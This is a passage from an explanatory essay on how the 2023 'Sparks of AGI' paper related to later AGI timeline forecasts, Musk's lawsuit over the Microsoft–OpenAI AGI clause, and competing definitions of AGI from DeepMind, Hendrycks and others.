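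Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the forecast for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier. This fits the idea that researchers had been persuaded of AI's generality. But distant dates have more room to move than near ones, and using GPT-4 for an afternoon could have persuaded researchers as easily as reading about it.

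### Hinton, Tegmark and the missing testimony

By his own account, the influential AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about machine intelligence before the paper came out. In a profile by Time (2023), he dates his "slow eureka moment" to February 2023. He had always thought the brain was better than the machines he was building, but he came to believe that "the digital intelligence we've got now may be better than the brain already." He left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. His account is retrospective and gives no date for AGI, but if his dating is right, neither GPT-4's public release nor the paper can have started the change, because both came later.

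Max Tegmark described a broader shift in September 2023, when he told Albergotti that leaders of AI companies and fellow researchers had moved their timelines from decades away to "two years from now, one year from now." These were people he happened to talk to, and the AI Impacts survey a month later suggests that they were not typical of the field. He also gave 2026 as the most recent prediction for AGI, apparently from Metaculus. That date matches the weaker Metaculus question, whose four tests could be passed by a system far less capable than the machine he was warning about.

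No forecaster seems to have publicly named the paper as a reason for changing their predicted date for AGI. The Decoder suggested that recent advances, especially in language models, had probably shifted the Metaculus community's forecast, and added that "even" Microsoft's researchers had been tempted to see AGI in GPT-4. In that account, the paper is another reaction to GPT-4. Irpan (2024), an AI researcher revisiting a timeline he had published in 2020, wrote that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without labels, had improved "way faster than I expected."

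In an undated note, Matuschak reached a conclusion similar to the paper's without relying on it. He called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because of its performance on a wide range of tests, and thought a specially tuned version could pass the first three of Metaculus's four weaker tests. People don't always know or report what influenced them, so the lack of testimony does not prove that the paper had no effect. But forecasters often explain their updates at length, and one would expect some of them to mention a major influence.

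### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Metaculus forecasters moved their median past the January 2026 date that The Decoder had reported. At the end of 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 14 October 2026. By mid-2025 it was 2 May 2027, sixteen months later than the date in The Decoder.

Metaculus' stronger forecast, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has barely moved in nearly two years. Its median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and is 15 April 2030 as of early December 2026. The robotics requirement may be part of the reason, since a system that only writes software cannot satisfy it.

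Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expects AGI sooner, although he defines it differently, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis had narrowed his forecast to two to three years.

Since 2023, forecasters have mostly attributed changes in their forecasts to what newer systems can do. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that this horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024. He had thought horizons might grow even faster, reaching eight hours by August 2025, and he revised his views when they did not.

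The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a simple model of how much AI speeds up programming, in which the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If programmers now work twice as fast with AI, one doubling brings them to three times and the next to five. The forecast depends heavily on the present speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave a median estimate of 2 and a rough lower bound of 1.04. Starting at 1.04 would put his forecast more than four doublings behind.

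Many forecasters have since found they were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. Those who had been too optimistic were mainly the leaders of AI companies, and only slightly. Todd attributes the progress to larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

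In 2023 the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. In January 2026 a Planned Obsolescence writer predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Within months she thought she had been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

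## Did the paper lead to stricter definitions of AGI?

Researchers proposed stricter definitions of AGI after the Sparks paper came out, but they were mostly responding to wider confusion about the word. That confusion had also become a legal problem, because a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the term and left OpenAI's board to decide when it applied. Metaculus, by contrast, had told its forecasters in advance what would count as AGI.

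### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in September 2020. According to Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders, the license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had similarly said the license was supposed to expire once the company achieved AGI.

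Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, claiming that its founders had agreed to develop AGI for humanity, not for private profit. Four times in his *Complaint* (2024), he quoted the Sparks paper's description of GPT-4 as an early "yet still incomplete" version of AGI. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license.

The quotation helped Musk's case because it came from Microsoft's own employees, who had no reason to help him take GPT-4 away from their employer. But an incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI, and the license as he described it gave Microsoft's researchers no say in whether GPT-4 qualified. He also cited exam results, including 77% on a sommelier test, and concluded that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks." OpenAI's charter is stricter. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform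 humans at most economically valuable work," and GPT-4 met neither part of that definition.

The license also complicates the charge that the paper was corporate hype. Calling GPT-4 an early AGI was good publicity, but Microsoft stood to lose its rights to any system that OpenAI's board declared AGI. The researchers probably did not expect anyone to read the description as a legal claim.

Musk had a stronger argument about who would decide whether a system was AGI. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of its members left when he returned days later. Musk alleged that Altman had picked their replacements with Microsoft's approval, and that they had every reason to delay a finding of AGI. He wrote that AGI would be like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always a day away. A vague definition would make delay easy, since the directors could always point to some ability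 that the latest system lacked.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent," Fortune reported. Musk dropped it in June 2024 and sued again in federal court in August. His new *Complaint* (2024) led with fraud, alleging that Altman had tricked him into co-founding and funding a sham nonprofit. A jury could consider that claim without defining AGI. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk never got the ruling on GPT-4 that he had originally sought.

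In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed the worry about a captured board, but the experts would still have had to agree on what counted as AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, meant to simplify the partnership. It dropped the AGI clause and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive license through 2032, as The Decoder reported. The license therefore had a fixed end date that didn't depend on a definition of AGI.

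### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to define the term more precisely (Morris et al., 2023). They observed that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give 100 related but different answers. They wanted shared definitions so that people could compare systems, assess risks and write clear rules.

Morris and colleagues cite the Sparks paper in their opening paragraph for the belief that "sparks" of AGI already exist, which they list as one of several expert opinions. They cite it again in a passage about testing, as one of several examples of open-ended evaluation that relies on human judgment. They suspected that such tasks, though hard to turn into a benchmark, would reflect real-world use better than traditional metrics. This partly defends the method that Sap and Marcus had attacked. But the Sparks paper's definition is not among the nine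 they analyze, which include the Turing test and OpenAI's charter. They would surely have included it if they had been writing mainly to answer Microsoft.

From those nine definitions they drew six principles for a good one:

- It should concern what a system can do, whether or not it thinks, understands or is conscious.
- It should measure both generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it does them.
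- It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
- It should require only that a system could do the work, since laws or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use.
- Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
- It should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end.

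The first principle sets aside much of the 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 really understood anything. The second and sixth produce a grid with two columns for generality and six rows for performance. The examples below come from the DeepMind team, which called them approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
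| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

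From level 2 up, the percentiles rank a system only against adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of literate adults. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. The chatbots of 2023 were one level below it.

A general system can perform above its overall level on some tasks. The grid rates leading language models as "Emerging AGI" overall, but as competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mistakes the rating on these tasks for the overall one, reporting that DeepMind had classed current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI.

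Autonomy has a separate scale, because a capable system doesn't have to act alone. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4, AI serves as a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, and an expert that leads while people guide it. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes the higher levels possible, but designers still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues thought an Emerging AGI would probably work as a consultant and might work as a collaborator. They expected mass job losses to become a risk around Expert AGI, and most concerns about human extinction to arise at the top two performance levels. On this account, one could accept that GPT-4 was an early AGI without thinking it posed the dangers that the pause letter described.

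The framework is less strict than its percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, and they left open which tasks a system must master and what share of them it must pass. They also called the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. GPT-4 could pick up a task within a session but retained nothing afterward, so on a strict reading it would not belong in the general column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed five levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that DeepMind's grid treats generality as all or nothing. Two columns describe a system like GPT-4 badly, because it was very broad but had conspicuous gaps.

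### The claim that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, a month before the DeepMind paper, the prominent AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here." They went further than Bubeck's team, which had called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, the essay treats generality as the key property of AGI and argues that models such as GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and Claude were general enough to qualify, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text and learn from a few examples.

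Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that it must come with performance. In their view, a model that can write code and do mathematics, but is often wrong, is not yet good enough at enough things. Their reply is persuasive if the term "AGI" is meant to describe what a machine can be trusted to do. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a point about the term's history. The word "general" originally distinguished such systems from ones that only play chess, and by that standard the language models of 2023 were clearly general.

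### A percentage score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the numbers that DeepMind had left out. The paper has 33 authors, including people from several sides of the 2023 debate. Hendrycks had organized the extinction statement, Tegmark had organized the pause letter, and Marcus had called the Sparks paper a press release. They agreed to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult."

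Hendrycks and colleagues based their test for AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The researchers turned it into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system reaches AGI at 100%.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
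|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4's zeros are striking because the Sparks paper defined intelligence partly as the ability to reason, plan and learn from experience. In this scheme, GPT-4 scored zero in both on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning, and long-term memory storage, which includes lasting learning. Microsoft had tested an earlier and reportedly stronger version, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Bubeck's team looked for surprising successes, while Hendrycks and colleagues went through a fixed list of abilities,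 many of them easy for people.

Bubeck had pointed out that people who write exams for humans take memory for granted. That is a good reason to test machines on each ability separately, and also a reason to doubt that a theory of how abilities cluster in people will fit machines. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes *A Definition of AGI* for using a simple average, which lets great strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads 57% as "more than halfway to AGI," but it doesn't affect the definition itself, because a system can reach 100% only by having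 no gaps.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and praises the one from Hendrycks and colleagues for saying exactly whom the machine has to match. But it finds another ambiguity in their definition, which doesn't say whether a system may wait for a prompt or has to act on its own. OpenAI's charter treats acting autonomously as essential.

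### DeepMind's second framework

DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and her co-author Shane Legg. The paper presents *Levels of AGI* as a first step and tries to specify the missing measurements. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

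Evaluators would test each faculty by giving many tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. These percentages would not be combined into a single score, so an average could not hide a weakness.

Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private and an independent party to check both the questions and the results. Those rules would have prevented the main problems with the Sparks paper, whose readers could not tell what GPT-4 had seen in training or repeat the tests on the same version. But the comparison group is less demanding than in 2023. Systems are now compared with a cross-section of adults who finished high school, rather than with people skilled at each task. The profiles in the paper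 are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues admit that good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### One model, several verdicts

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call the GPT-4 of 2023 AGI because it could do so many kinds of thing, while Bubeck's team considered it an early and incomplete AGI. DeepMind's grid lists ChatGPT but not GPT-4. However, Morris and colleagues placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which covered GPT-4, at the Emerging AGI level. That makes GPT-4 AGI in name, but below the level at which most people would use the word.

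GPT-4 was not AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it worked only when prompted and could not outperform people at most jobs. A Brookings article that also discussed the Sparks paper noted that, of the definitions in its table, only OpenAI's required outperforming humans rather than just matching them. GPT-4 also falls short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, with a score of 27%. Burnell and colleagues' method can't be used to classify GPT-4 until someone runs the tests, though GPT-4 would presumably fall below most people on learning and memory.

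People could agree on how GPT-4 did in the paper's egg-stacking and unicorn-drawing tests and still disagree about whether it was an early form of AGI. More experiments on GPT-4 would not have settled this, because people disagreed about whether breadth is enough, how reliable a system has to be, and whether a system that keeps no memory between conversations can count as general.

### Giving up the word

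Some researchers concluded that the field should stop organizing itself around AGI. Morris and colleagues had called human-level intelligence a "north-star goal" for many in AI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement about the goal, and that researchers should pursue more specific ones. The definitions they collect support their argument, since a laboratory could meet one and still be far from meeting another. One requires only resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires every human cognitive skill at a level above the smartest humans.

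This advice is good for someone designing an experiment but harder to follow in public debate, where people want a word for the prospect of machines that can do most of what humans do. If the term "AGI" disappeared, they would probably invent another. Greater precision also doesn't guarantee agreement, since there are now many precise definitions of AGI.

Company leaders had their own reasons to back away from the term "AGI". In August 2025 Altman said it was not a very useful term, while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still depended on it. Leaders did not abandon the term entirely, since Hassabis was still giving forecasts for AGI in late 2026.

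In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues revived the claim that AGI had arrived, this time about much stronger models. They argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence, and that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. Marcus published a reply rejecting the claim. His 2022 definition of AGI requires human-level reliability as well as flexibility, so a system that handles most problems brilliantly but fails at something simple would not qualify.
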